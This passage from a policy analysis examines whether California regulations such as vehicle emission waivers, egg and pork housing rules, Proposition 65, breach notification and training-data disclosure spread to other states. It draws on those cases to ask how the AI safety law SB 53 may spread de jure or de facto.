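States may also avoid strict environmental rules for fear of losing factories. Vogel and Kagan reported that such rules had little effect on where firms locate. *Environmental Federalism* (Millimet 2014) surveys later studies with better data and finds consistent effects in the most polluting industries. One study found that counties under the stricter federal air rules gained 26 to 45 per cent fewer new plants, depending on the industry. Another estimated that such counties lost roughly 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987 relative to other counties. Environmental costs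 are too small to matter this much in most industries, but a state that competes with California for chemical plants has a reason not to match its rules.

Cars are different because few states make many of them. Millimet quotes the political scientist Barry Rabe, who observed that the states allied with California on vehicle emissions had no large car industries, so most of the cost fell elsewhere. Similarly, a state with no frontier developer can copy SB 53 and leave nearly all the cost of compliance to companies based in other states. That makes de jure spread easier than the weak result on pollution spending suggests.

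### Other explanations for a positive result

β can be positive even if trade did not spread the rule. Standards could rise everywhere at once, for example because catalytic converters become cheaper. Giving each year its own term in the equation removes any change common to all countries. The results for car standards and labour laws still hold with these terms, but the result for labour practices does not. The terms do not remove a trend confined to some countries. If countries that export to Europe also receive more European advice on regulation, β will include the effect of that advice.

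The labour study is also weaker than the car study because its main results mix comparisons between countries with comparisons over time. When Greenhill and colleagues compare each country only with itself, they report significant results only if they leave out income and population.

Causation could also run the other way. Importers may avoid countries with poor labour rights, so good laws may attract strict customers. To test this, Greenhill and colleagues predicted trade between each pair of countries from distance, size, income, common language, colonial history and similar factors, which recent labour practices could hardly have caused. They then recalculated exposure from the predicted trade, and the result for laws held.

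The car studies have no equivalent check. Perkins and Neumayer measure exposure in earlier years, which helps only if governments do not tighten rules to win future exports. They acknowledge that some governments may do this. In Saikawa's data, car exports from Brazil and China grew rapidly after each country adopted emission standards, as would be expected if the standards had helped create the trade.

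Trading partners also tend to resemble each other. Predicting trade from language and colonial history does not solve this problem, because countries that share a language or colonial past may copy each other's laws even if they trade little. Greenhill and colleagues added separate measures of these ties and found that the effect of trade on labour laws barely changed, while its effect on labour practices was no longer significant. Shared colonial history also affected the laws. American states may likewise copy states that resemble them. Matisoff and Edwards (2013), in *Kindred Spirits or Intergovernmental Competition?*, studied state energy policies from 1990 to 2010 and found more evidence of learning among states with similar political cultures than of policies spreading between neighbours.

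These explanations are hard to separate even within a single country. China, for example, adopted European car standards in 2000, and managers and researchers there told Saikawa about lobbying by firms that already had the technology. Saikawa attributes the decision partly to export pressure. Yet Saikawa and Urpelainen, in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, argue that exports cannot explain it, because local manufacturers could not compete abroad. They propose that developing countries use strict standards to obtain technology from foreign companies.

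### The same number for upward and downward pressure

The regression estimates whether countries move towards their customers' standards, and β is positive whether they move up or down. In the labour study, a significant minority of countries exported to markets with weaker labour rights, on average, than their own. Typical scores also fell during the period, for both the developing countries and their markets. Greenhill and colleagues still interpret the result as upward pressure, because governments rarely weaken their labour laws. They suggest that a government under competitive pressure is more likely to stop enforcing them. This is plausible, but the regression does not test it.

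They also found that countries more open to flows of capital had weaker labour rights, which is closer to the Delaware effect. A country can experience both effects at once, the California effect through its customers and the Delaware effect through its investors.

### Laws, certificates and conduct

The studies of car standards and labour laws measure de jure spread, so they cannot test the main claim about SB 53, which is that it spreads de facto. Perkins and Neumayer's account of the car industry suggests that firms often apply only part of a strict rule where the law does not require it. Manufacturers share engines between countries, so a car sold under a lax rule may have an engine designed for a strict one. But they usually fit catalytic converters to suit each country's law, because the better ones cost much more. Cleaner cars also need cleaner fuel, which refineries seldom supply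 until a government requires it, so in this case de facto spread stalls without de jure spread.

The labour practices score comes closer to measuring conduct, because it counts the kinds of abuse reported by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization and a trade union confederation, such as violence against union organisers and dismissals for joining a union. The weak result suggests that a government can satisfy foreign buyers by passing a law it does not enforce.

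Firms choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, so it is the closest measure here of de facto spread. But a firm can be certified by setting up a management system and committing to improvement, without showing that it pollutes less. In Potoski and Prakash (2014), *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, the effect of certification on pollution depended on how strict the country's own regulations were. Publishing a framework under SB 53 likewise does not prove that a developer acts more safely, though California can enforce the framework's promises.

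### Why no such regression is possible for SB 53

The car study could compare countries that exported heavily to strict markets with countries that exported almost nothing. SB 53 doesn't allow a similar comparison because nearly all of the few companies it covers sell throughout the United States, so there is no comparable group of large developers that stays out of California. Smaller developers are a poor substitute because they differ in resources and in the risks their models pose. A regression on state laws would be no better because only two other states have followed California.

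The evidence on SB 53 therefore has to come from each company's record. The labour study gives a reason to examine documents and practices separately and to expect documents to change first. In that study, labour practices responded to foreign markets only after three years, if at all, and by December 2026 SB 53 had been in force for eleven months.

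## Product rules: cars, eggs and pork

California has regulated car exhaust since the 1960s and the housing of hens and pigs since 2015. Firms' responses to these rules support the California effect less than its name suggests. Carmakers sold separate versions in California for decades and stopped mainly as other governments adopted similar standards. Egg and pork producers also split their production between California and other markets.

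### The waiver and the "49-state car"

States are generally free to regulate air pollution, but the Clean Air Act leaves emissions from new vehicles mainly to the federal government. California is the one important exception, as the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) explains. The state had exhaust standards before the federal government did, and when Congress in 1967 barred states from setting their own, it let California apply for a waiver. California must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. A later amendment lets other states adopt California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

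From the 1970s into the 1990s, carmakers often met both federal and California emission limits by building two versions of a model, a "California car" and a "49-state car". For 1975 models, the federal limit on hydrocarbons was 1.5 grams per mile and California's was 0.9. The two versions shared a body and usually an engine but differed in emission equipment or tuning. California stopped its residents from buying the dirtier version in a neighboring state by refusing, with some exceptions, to register a car with under 7,500 miles unless the maker had certified it for California. This split compliance worked because the extra equipment cost money on every car and the state could tell the versions apart.

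### How the standards spread

The California Air Resources Board's *Pollution standards authorized by the California waiver* credits the state's regulations with the catalytic converter, first required on 1975 models, and the "check engine" light, required from 1988. The board, which writes the standards, adds that an average new car emits over 99 per cent less smog-forming pollution than a 1970s car, in California and nationwide. California led on technology, but federal law helped spread it to the rest of the country. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90 per cent cut in car emissions nationwide, so most 1975 models needed converters in other states too. In 1990 it required diagnostic systems nationwide and set new exhaust limits that largely matched ones California had already adopted.

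Carmakers had more choice over the next step. In 1990 California introduced its low-emission vehicle programme, which the National Research Council considers an important milestone for both Californian and federal standards. New York and Massachusetts adopted it, and other northeastern states were considering it. The carmakers then volunteered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required, in the Northeast from the 1999 model year and in the rest of the country from 2001. In return, most northeastern states agreed not to impose California's programme. Stricter federal standards began to replace the deal in 2004. The carmakers chose uniform compliance, but they did so under the threat that more states would legislate.

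Something similar happened in 2019, when the Trump administration was preparing to weaken federal greenhouse gas standards. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet certain limits nationwide. These limits were somewhat looser than the federal standards then in force, so the companies applied a compromise across the country rather than California's full rule.

Carmakers will design vehicles for different standards when it pays, as the history of the 49-state car shows. This contradicts the usual explanation for why California's rules had become the de facto national standard, which & the West, a Stanford publication, gave that same year: carmakers "do not design vehicles for different standards." But they had less reason to do so by 2019, when about a dozen states followed California and together accounted for about a third of American car sales. In the firm's cost calculation,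 raising the strict market's share from 12 to 33 per cent cuts the cost of extending the rule to everyone else by about a quarter. Federal standards also moved closer to California's, which made the remaining difference cheaper to eliminate. It is hard to say exactly how much each factor contributed, but most of the large steps outside California followed a federal rule, adoption by other states or the threat of it.

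Carmakers still sold different cars in different states when complying with California's rules was expensive. California also requires them to sell a certain number of zero-emission cars. Fiat met this requirement with an electric version of its 500, which it sold in the United States only in California and Oregon. In 2014 its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, said the company lost $14,000 on each one.

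### Congress's action against the waivers

In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three of California's waivers as "rules". This brought them under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent federal rules by simple majority and bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rule again. Congress passed resolutions against all three, and President Trump signed them in June. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists the California regulations that lost their waivers:

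- Advanced Clean Cars II, which would have phased out sales of new petrol cars by 2035
- Advanced Clean Trucks, which required manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission trucks
- a tighter limit on nitrogen oxides from heavy-duty engines

California and ten other states sued the same day in federal court in San Francisco. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge appeared open to dismissing at least some of their claims, according to *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026). The case still appears to be undecided.

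The EPA then sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, the oldest from 2009, and reclassified another two in July, according to the court's opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*. Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards* notes that the agency has granted California more than 100 waivers and had never before treated one as a rule. California sued again, this time in Washington, D.C. In early September, Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the EPA's attempt to have Congress review the four waivers, as DieselNet's *US judge blocks EPA effort to repeal California emission waivers* (2026) reported. Her order does not restore the three waivers that Congress has already cancelled.

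States that copied California's car rules also depend on its waivers, because federal law lets them enforce a California standard only if the standard has one. When Congress cancelled the three waivers, neither California nor the other states could enforce the rules those waivers covered.

### Housing rules for hens and pigs

In 2008, 63 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 2, which required the state's farms to give hens, veal calves and breeding sows enough room to turn around, lie down, stand up and stretch their limbs. Californian egg farmers would have been at a disadvantage if shops could still buy cheaper eggs from caged hens in Iowa, so the legislature passed AB 1437, which applied the hen standard to eggs from other states. Both laws took effect in January 2015, and in practice each hen needed 116 square inches of floor space.

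Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, raised this to 144 square inches and banned cages for laying hens from 2022. It also required at least 24 square feet for each breeding sow. Shops in California may not sell fresh pork from the offspring of a sow kept in less space, wherever the farm is, although sausage and ground pork are exempt. The Supreme Court upheld the law in May 2023, and the state began partial enforcement of the pork rule that July and full enforcement in January 2024.

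These rules regulate how a product is made by restricting its sale. A pork chop looks the same however much room the sow had, so California relies on certification and on keeping compliant meat separate throughout the supply chain. This system also lets a producer supply California from some barns and the rest of the country from others.

The egg and pork industries mostly split, with some farms converting to serve California and others carrying on as before. Both sides in the legal disputes tended to describe a simpler choice. Six states that sued over the egg rules argued that farmers had to either convert at great expense or abandon California and flood other states with their eggs, according to the ABA Journal's *California's ban on standard-caged birds poses a chicken-egg problem*. Supporters of Proposition 12 replied that nobody has to sell in California, as Dowell Lashmet (2025) told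 a congressional committee.

### What happened to egg prices

Purdue University's *California animal welfare laws led to higher egg prices, lower production* (2017) describes two analyses of the 2015 rules by the agricultural economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk. They first used sixteen years of monthly data to forecast how many eggs California would have produced without the rules, and found that actual production was about 35 per cent lower by July 2016. They then used supermarket scanner data to compare how prices changed after the rules took effect in three Californian markets and three markets elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes price movements common to both groups. Eggs in the Californian markets cost an average of about 22 per cent more over 22 months than they would have without the rules. The increase was about 33 per cent at first and fell to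 about 9 per cent in the last six months.

Out-of-state farmers had made up for California's falling production until the rules took effect. Imports then dropped because many of these farmers did not meet the standard. Mullally thought the later fall in the price effect might be partly due to a glut of eggs after the 2015 bird flu outbreak, which made it easier to redirect supplies to California. The 9 per cent figure may therefore understate the long-run effect.

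Malone and Lusk (2016), in *Putting the Chicken Before the Egg Price*, estimated a much larger effect. They compared daily prices in California with national ones and found that Californians paid between $0.48 and $1.08 more per dozen, depending on the method. They put the annual loss to the state's consumers at $400 million to $850 million, whereas Mullally and Lusk expected future losses of at least $25 million a year. The estimates may differ partly because Malone and Lusk observed a shorter period after the change, and that period included the bird flu outbreak.

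Prices and farming methods outside the state matter more for the California effect. Carter, Schaefer and Scheitrum (2021), in *Piecemeal Farm Regulation and the U.S. Commerce Clause*, found that California's rules raised egg prices across the United States in both the short and long run, and that consumers in other states bore the largest share of the cost. They also found that the rules "bifurcated" production outside California, with some farms adopting the new housing and others not, and that trade between states became more concentrated.

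A household in Texas could therefore pay more for eggs because of California's law and still get eggs from a hen in a small cage. Faunalytics, an animal advocacy research group, reports in *California's Standards For Confining Farm Animals Initiative*, its summary of the same study, that a larger share of American hens ended up in housing that met California's standard. But farms that converted to sell to California are part of split compliance. Uniform compliance would require them to also convert the hens that supply everyone else.

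Large buyers also pushed farmers to go cage-free. By 2018 many retailers had promised to sell only cage-free eggs. To meet these promises and the state mandates, farmers would have had to move three-quarters of the nation's 320 million hens out of cages, according to Route Fifty's *Cage-Free-Egg Laws Spur Cage Match Between States* (2018). A national supermarket chain's promise can change practices on farms that no state's cage-free law covers. California's influence on these promises would be hard to separate from that of animal welfare campaigns and other states' laws.

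### What happened to pork prices

Economists at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published early figures in March 2024. DTN's *California Pork Prices Spike on Prop 12* (2024) reported that prices for the pork cuts covered by Proposition 12 had risen by about 20 per cent on average in California relative to the rest of the country, and loin prices by 41 per cent. The University of California's agriculture division (UC ANR) expected the effects to be smaller once the industry had fully adjusted.

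The gap mostly persisted over the next two years. *California Retail Pork Prices and Consumption* (Lwin, Steinbach and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at North Dakota State University and the USDA, applied the egg study's difference-in-differences method to weekly scanner data up to June 2025. It found that the law raised prices of the covered cuts by about 20 per cent, with a slightly larger effect in 2025 than in 2023. Californians bought about 15 per cent less pork. The price of sausage, which is exempt and so served as a check, did not change significantly.

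*Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to January 2026 and added wholesale records. It compared California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, with the other 48 states. After full enforcement began, the gap between retail pork prices in California and in those 48 states averaged 72.7 cents a pound more than before the law.

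| Product | California price relative to other states, before | After full enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Loins | 2.0% lower | 29.8% higher |
| Ribs | 5.1% lower | 16.8% higher |
| Bacon | 7.9% higher | 24.1% higher |
| Ham | 31.8% lower | 18.0% lower |
| Sausage (exempt) | 8.6% higher | 8.6% higher |

### What a lasting price gap means

Suppose compliance adds 50 cents to the cost of a pound of pork. If every farm complied, Ohioans would pay the extra 50 cents too, and the gap between Californian and Ohioan prices would stay about the same. If only the farms that supply California complied, the price would rise by 50 cents in California alone. Traders would normally close that gap by buying cheaper pork in Ohio and selling it in California, but the law bans the sale of noncompliant pork there. A price gap that opens when a rule takes effect and then persists is therefore a sign that producers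 are complying only for the state that imposed the rule.

The test has several weaknesses. California's groceries generally cost more because wages and rents are higher, as Lwin and colleagues point out, so only a change in the price gap, not its size, counts as evidence. Something else that happened in California at the same time might have caused the change, although the steady price of sausage makes that unlikely for pork. A temporary shortage while farms convert can also widen the gap, but two years is a long time for a shortage to last without easing. Finally, if pork that no longer qualifies for sale in California lowered prices in other states, the gap would exceed the cost of compliance.

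Retail margins are a bigger problem. Lwin and colleagues estimate that full enforcement added only 24.2 cents a pound to the wholesale premium for compliant pork, a third of the increase in California's retail price gap, so most of the extra cost to shoppers arose after the meat left the packing plant. Shops may face higher costs for handling a separate product or may be taking a larger profit; the data don't show which. Higher margins in California could produce a price gap even if every farm in the country complied.

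The absence of a price gap between states would not prove uniform compliance either. If a rule costs very little to follow, firms can sell two versions of a product without a visible difference in price. And if the rule raises prices everywhere, as Carter and colleagues found for eggs, a comparison between states misses part of its effect.

The evidence for pork is more direct. Compliant meat made up 5.3 per cent of reported wholesale volume from January 2024 to January 2026, and its share never exceeded about 7.2 per cent. California buys about 7 per cent of the pork sold in American shops, so the industry evidently converted about enough production to serve the states that require it and left the rest alone. A larger share of pork producers, 27 per cent, had invested in compliance or were doing so, according to USDA data in E&E News' *New USDA data shows California's animal welfare law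 increased pork prices*, but many of them probably converted only some of their barns.

Some compliant pork does reach other states. Packers sell nearly all the ribs from compliant hogs with the compliant label but much of the ham without it, some of it in other states, where people may eat it without knowing that it meets California's standard. From the volume of labelled ribs, Lwin and colleagues calculate that packers slaughtered at least 11.95 million compliant hogs in about two years. American plants slaughter roughly 130 million hogs a year, so this minimum is between 4 and 5 per cent of the total over that period.

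### Federal challenges to the housing rules

The Justice Department sued California over its egg rules in July 2025, arguing that they raised prices for American families and conflicted with a federal law on egg inspection. In March 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the case because the government had not shown standing, a concrete injury that entitles it to sue, according to National Law Review's *District Court Rules that DOJ Has No Standing* (2026). The judge did not decide whether federal law overrides the egg rules, but allowed the government to amend its complaint, according to Law&Crime.

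Pork producers have also had little success. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the Iowa Pork Producers Association's challenge to Proposition 12. A year later, it turned down an appeal by the meat processor Triumph Foods against the Massachusetts law. *AG Campbell Secures Final Victory In Triumph Foods Lawsuit* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes that decision as the end of a years-long dispute. Triumph also filed a separate suit against Proposition 12 in 2025.

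The industry's other route is Congress. The House's draft of the farm bill, a large package of agricultural law, included the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have overturned state rules of this kind. The Senate Agriculture Committee rejected similar language by 11 votes to 10, according to the AG Information Network of the West's *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language* (2026). SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026) reported that leaders of the House and Senate committees released a compromise text on 6 December 2026 that leaves the provision out. The bill's supporters hope Congress will vote on it before the end of the year.

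### When firms split

Firms in these industries made two versions when the rule added substantially to the cost of each unit and they could keep the compliant goods separate. A pig farmer who gave every sow 24 square feet would pay for space that most customers do not require, and packers already have a label to tell the two kinds of pork apart. Carmakers could fit different equipment to the same model, and registration rules kept the 49-state version out of California. Carmakers moved towards a single version once federal standards and other states' adoption of California's standards had removed much of the saving from building two.

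The documents SB 53 requires add no cost per user, so the record of cars and pork gives little reason to expect developers to produce separate versions for California. That record is more relevant to safeguards that add a cost to every answer, such as a second model that checks each response for dangerous content. If that check were expensive enough, a developer might run it only for Californians.

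## Disclosure rules: toxic warnings, data breaches and company reports

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and California has several older ones. They are closer precedents than the rules on cars and pork because disclosure usually costs little per customer. Their effects outside California have depended on who receives the information and whether a company would rather change its conduct than disclose it.

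### Proposition 65 and the duty to warn

Nearly two-thirds of California's voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people about significant exposure to chemicals that the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list had 879 entries in August 2026, according to the paper *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*. The duty to warn covers consumer products, processed food, workplaces and premises such as parking garages, and begins a year after the state lists a chemical.

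The threshold for a warning is low. For a carcinogen, it is the exposure that would cause one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it is a thousandth of the dose at which studies observe no effect. The state has published "safe harbor" levels for several hundred chemicals, and a company does not have to give a warning if its product stays below the relevant level.

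Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, attribute much of the law's force to private lawsuits. If no public prosecutor is pursuing a violation, anyone can sue after giving 60 days' notice and keep a quarter of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 per violation. By 2017 the law had produced more than 22,000 such notices and more than 5,000 suits.

A manufacturer that finds a listed chemical in its product can add a warning or remove enough of the chemical to avoid one. Printing the warning on every package shows it to customers across the country, while printing it only for California means managing two sets of packaging. A flooring company told the researchers that customers in other states might not know about these labels and would become needlessly anxious. An electronics manufacturer thought Californians had grown tired of the warnings but customers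 elsewhere had not. The label may therefore hurt sales more outside California than inside it. Changing the formula for all customers avoids the label, the separate packaging and the risk of a lawsuit.

Retailers and brands pass this pressure on to their suppliers. The pharmacy chain CVS tells suppliers not to send it products that need a Proposition 65 warning if a safe and effective alternative exists. One large household brand gives its fragrance makers a list of permitted ingredients. When it expected the state to list some of these ingredients, it had the fragrances reformulated in advance. Some companies did not know what their products contained until the law gave them a reason to ask. A consultant described telling clients who thought a product had 10 ingredients that it had 42, including three on the state's list.

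Polsky and Schwarzman drew these accounts from 17 interviews that their colleague Jennifer Ohayon conducted in 2018 with manufacturers, retailers, consultants and institutional buyers. Ohayon approached the five largest companies in each sector and some leading "green" businesses, and only some agreed to talk. A fuller study by the three researchers used 32 interviews. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) gives its main results:

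- 78 per cent of interviewees said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products.
- 81 per cent of the manufacturers said they used it to decide which chemicals to avoid.
- 63 per cent of the manufacturers said it also led them to reformulate products sold outside California.

The last figure is the most direct evidence of a California effect, and it suggests that uniform compliance was common but not universal. However, it comes from a small group of volunteers describing their own conduct. Polsky had also litigated Proposition 65 cases for the state, and the 2020 article explicitly leaves the law's drawbacks for others to discuss. Still, companies have little apparent reason to exaggerate the influence of a law that many of them dislike.

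### Chemicals in Americans' blood and urine

If manufacturers reformulated their products nationwide, people outside California should have less of the listed chemicals in their bodies. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in data on 37 chemicals from 1999 to 2016, taken from a federal health survey that tests about 5,000 people a year. California listed 11 of the chemicals before that period, 11 during it and four afterwards. The other 11 were unlisted relatives of listed chemicals.

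For the 11 chemicals listed during the period, they estimated a difference-in-differences model, the method that economists used for egg and pork prices:

ln(cᵢ) = α + βXᵢ + θPᵢ + φCᵢ + π(Pᵢ × Cᵢ) + eᵢ

Here cᵢ is the concentration in person i. Pᵢ is 1 if the chemical was already on the list when that person gave a sample, and Cᵢ is 1 if the person lived in California. Xᵢ contains age, sex, income and similar characteristics. The change after listing is θ for people outside California and θ + π for Californians, so π is the difference between the two changes.

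For bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, θ was −0.5, which means concentrations outside California were roughly 40 per cent lower after listing. The estimate of π was 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero. Average concentrations fell after listing for six of the 11 chemicals, and the change did not differ significantly between Californians and other Americans for any of them.

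This similarity could mean that companies changed their products nationwide to comply with the law, or that the law had no effect and exposure was falling everywhere for other reasons. Comparing California with other states cannot show which explanation is right, because a nationwide change in products would also affect people in the other states.

Concentrations fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals that were not on the list during the survey period, a higher proportion than among those listed during it, so this comparison does not favor the law. Consumer campaigns had turned buyers against parabens, a group of preservatives that the state never listed. The federal government had negotiated a phase-out of two long-lasting fluorinated chemicals years before California listed them. The survey also tends to include chemicals that already worry scientists, so companies and regulators often have other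 reasons to reduce them. The model compares averages before and after listing, so it also counts declines that began before listing.

Evidence of substitution is more persuasive. Median BPA levels fell by 15 per cent between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 survey rounds, while levels of bisphenol S, a close relative that California had not listed, rose by 20 per cent. Companies seem to have made similar swaps among phthalates, which make plastic flexible. As levels of one listed phthalate, DEHP, declined, levels of a substitute called DiNP rose. After California listed DiNP in 2013, its median level fell by 65 per cent between the same two rounds. A general trend towards safer products would not easily explain a move from listed chemicals to similar unlisted ones. These swaps also mean that the rule's national spread did not always make people safer.

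Even in this case, other pressures added to the law's effect. Other states, Congress and foreign governments restricted phthalates from the mid-2000s. In 2015, campaigners found the main family of phthalates in 58 per cent of the vinyl flooring samples they tested from major retailers. They found none in 2018, after retailers had promised to drop them. According to Polsky and Schwarzman, lawsuits under Proposition 65 in 2010 and 2011 had apparently failed to clean up the industry, but the listing of DiNP gave campaigners an opportunity to press retailers.

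In *Informing Californians’ Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures*, OEHHA, the state office that maintains the list, presents the two studies as confirmation that the law works. Knox and colleagues are more cautious. They consider the law's influence very likely in a few cases, such as DEHP, but say the data made it difficult to identify the cause of most trends. Schwarzman told Scientific American that such data exist for only a tiny fraction of the listed chemicals (*California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They’re Quietly Dropping Them*).

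The law seems to have changed products across the country but factories mainly in California. An Environmental Defense Fund analysis of the law's first decade, cited by Polsky and Schwarzman, found that emissions of listed chemicals fell considerably more in California than nationwide. The theory predicts this for rules about production, because a company can clean up a plant in Los Angeles without changing its plant in Houston.

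Few governments copied Proposition 65's warning requirement. Its supporters hoped that other states and Congress would adopt it, but an attempt in Ohio failed in 1992. The law's list of chemicals spread more successfully. Regulators in Washington, Maine and Minnesota drew on it when deciding which chemicals in children's products to watch or restrict, and Oregon adopted Washington's list. For more than 200 chemicals on its list, Maine cites only Proposition 65 as its authority.

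### Breach notices and privacy rights

Since July 2003, California has required companies to notify residents when someone steals their personal data. The first famous test involved ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia that sold personal information to businesses. Criminals posing as legitimate businesses had opened accounts with it and obtained people's records, including Social Security numbers. ChoicePoint detected the fraud in October 2004. According to Insurance Journal (2005), the company said investigators then asked it to wait until January to tell consumers. It first wrote to about 35,000 people, all in California.

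The fraud had affected about 145,000 people across the country. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) notes that California was then the only state with such a law, so ChoicePoint had no equivalent duty to notify the other 110,000, who lived outside California. In February 2005, within days of the first news reports, the company announced that it would write to them too.

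Accounts differ on why ChoicePoint notified people outside California. The company said it had learned from investigators that the fraud ring was national, according to Associated Press' *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the company at first said it would not notify anyone outside California, then gave way after a public outcry. TeachPrivacy's *ChoicePoint Data Breach* also describes pressure from other states. New information from the police may have contributed, but the timing fits public pressure better.

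ChoicePoint followed California's law closely even where it did not apply. Claims Journal (2007) reports that the company used the law as a guide for its national mailing. According to the ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case*, ChoicePoint had counted victims by looking only at records that the thieves accessed after 1 July 2003, the day the law took effect. People in Ohio received notices because of a Californian law, but anyone whose record the thieves took before that date might not have received one.

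This was a California effect, but it did not depend on economies of scale, since ChoicePoint easily sorted its letters by state. Notifying only Californians failed because the 35,000 letters made the breach public and left people in other states wondering whether they were victims too. A smaller breach with less press coverage might not have produced the same pressure, and if a company did succeed in notifying only Californians, its case would be less likely to become well known.

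De jure spread followed quickly. Georgia's legislature received a bill modelled on California's law within days of the news, and the state senate had passed it by early April. Many other states then enacted breach laws, and by 2018 all fifty had one. In most serious cases, a company can no longer lawfully notify only Californians. Residents of other states now have a legal right to the kind of notice that one company had earlier sent them voluntarily.

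Companies can more easily limit privacy rights to one state's residents. The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018 and in force since 2020, lets residents see the data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Microsoft promised in 2019 to extend the law's core rights to customers throughout the United States. Other companies asked people to confirm that they lived in California, or showed the link for opting out of data sales only to visitors whose IP address appeared to be in the state. Extending the rights costs little for a company that mainly sells software, but a company that sells personal data loses revenue with each additional person who opts out. About twenty states have since passed broad privacy laws, many of them closer to Virginia's more business-friendly version than to California's.

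### Climate reports that cover the whole company

Like SB 53, California's two climate disclosure laws of 2023 use revenue to decide which companies they cover. SB 253 applies to American companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must publicly disclose their direct greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy, and later also the emissions of their suppliers and customers. SB 261 has a threshold of $500 million and requires companies to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. Both thresholds count a company's total revenue, including what it earns outside California.

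The reports also cover the whole company, so a manufacturer in Ohio with enough Californian business has to count emissions from its Ohio factories, even if those factories make nothing for California. The law itself has national reach, as SB 53 does if read literally, and the company can avoid the duty only by giving up its business in the state.

In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked SB 261 while it considered a free-speech challenge, but let SB 253 go ahead. The California Air Resources Board, which administers both laws, then said it would not enforce SB 261's January 2026 deadline while the order stood, and invited companies to submit reports voluntarily. The board set 10 August 2026 as the deadline for the first emissions reports under SB 253.

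Those first reports are weak evidence that companies changed their conduct. The board had said that for the first year it would accept figures based on information companies already had or were collecting. Many large companies also published emissions data before the law, for investors or because of European rules. A better test will come when companies have to report emissions from their suppliers and customers, which fewer companies measure. Even then, the law does not require a company to emit less.

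### What AI developers reveal about their training data

AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is the closest of these laws to SB 53 in subject. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of the data they used. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a developer must describe the sources and size of its datasets, how it cleaned them and whether it bought or licensed them. It must also disclose whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether it used synthetic (artificially generated) data.

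OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers posted public statements about their training data. The statements describe the data mostly by broad type, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users or contractors, and do not itemise the datasets. A novelist in Texas can read them as easily as one in California, but neither can find out from them whether a developer used a particular book.

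Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap, meaning that the law requires less information than is needed to meet its goals. To learn whether a developer used a particular book, the novelist would need a way to submit the title and get a yes or no answer, but the law requires only a description of the data. More detailed descriptions would help some readers but would not close this gap.

The statements are also hard to check. A model may have learned from a text without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot reliably reconstruct the training data by prompting the model. Finding out whether people consented to the use of their data would be even harder. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from people with direct knowledge, such as data workers or vendors. AB 2013 itself sets no penalty for a vague or false statement.

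Their third concern is whether disclosure changes anything. They cite the political scientist Archon Fung and colleagues, who studied 18 transparency policies and found that such policies often fail because the information is poor or those disclosing it find loopholes. AB 2013 gives a developer little reason to change its data, because it can comply with a general statement that reveals nothing embarrassing. Companies could not comply with Proposition 65 so vaguely, because the state decided which chemicals were dangerous, the standard warning mentioned cancer or reproductive harm, and private plaintiffs were ready to sue companies that omitted it.

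The European Union also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, so these statements cannot be attributed to California alone.

### Public documents and rights for residents

Once a company publishes a climate report, a summary of training data or an SB 53 framework, people in every state can read it. When a law requires notice to particular people or gives them a right, the company can limit compliance to California residents. ChoicePoint did this when it first mailed breach notices only to Californians, and some companies still do it with privacy requests. Product labels fall between these cases because a company can print a separate label for California but often prefers not to.

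SB 53 does not give ordinary users any personal notice or right, so developers have none to restrict to Californians. Its incident reports are confidential, whereas ChoicePoint's letters put pressure on the company because they reached tens of thousands of people.

SB 53's closest equivalent to a cancer warning is the duty to summarise the results of catastrophic risk assessments when releasing a new frontier model. A developer might fix a model before release to avoid publishing an alarming result, and if the fix were built into the model, every user would benefit. But the developer chooses the tests and writes the summary, whereas makers of flooring and shampoo controlled neither the list of chemicals nor who could sue them.

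## What the courts and Congress allow

A state rule can spread across the country only while federal law leaves it in place. The Constitution limits how far a state may burden trade with other states and what it may force a company to publish. Congress can override a state rule, as it did with three of California's vehicle standards. SB 53 would probably survive most court challenges, at least from companies that serve Californians. Congress is the bigger threat. The main House bill would take away California's power to enforce SB 53, although it would copy much of SB 53 into federal law.

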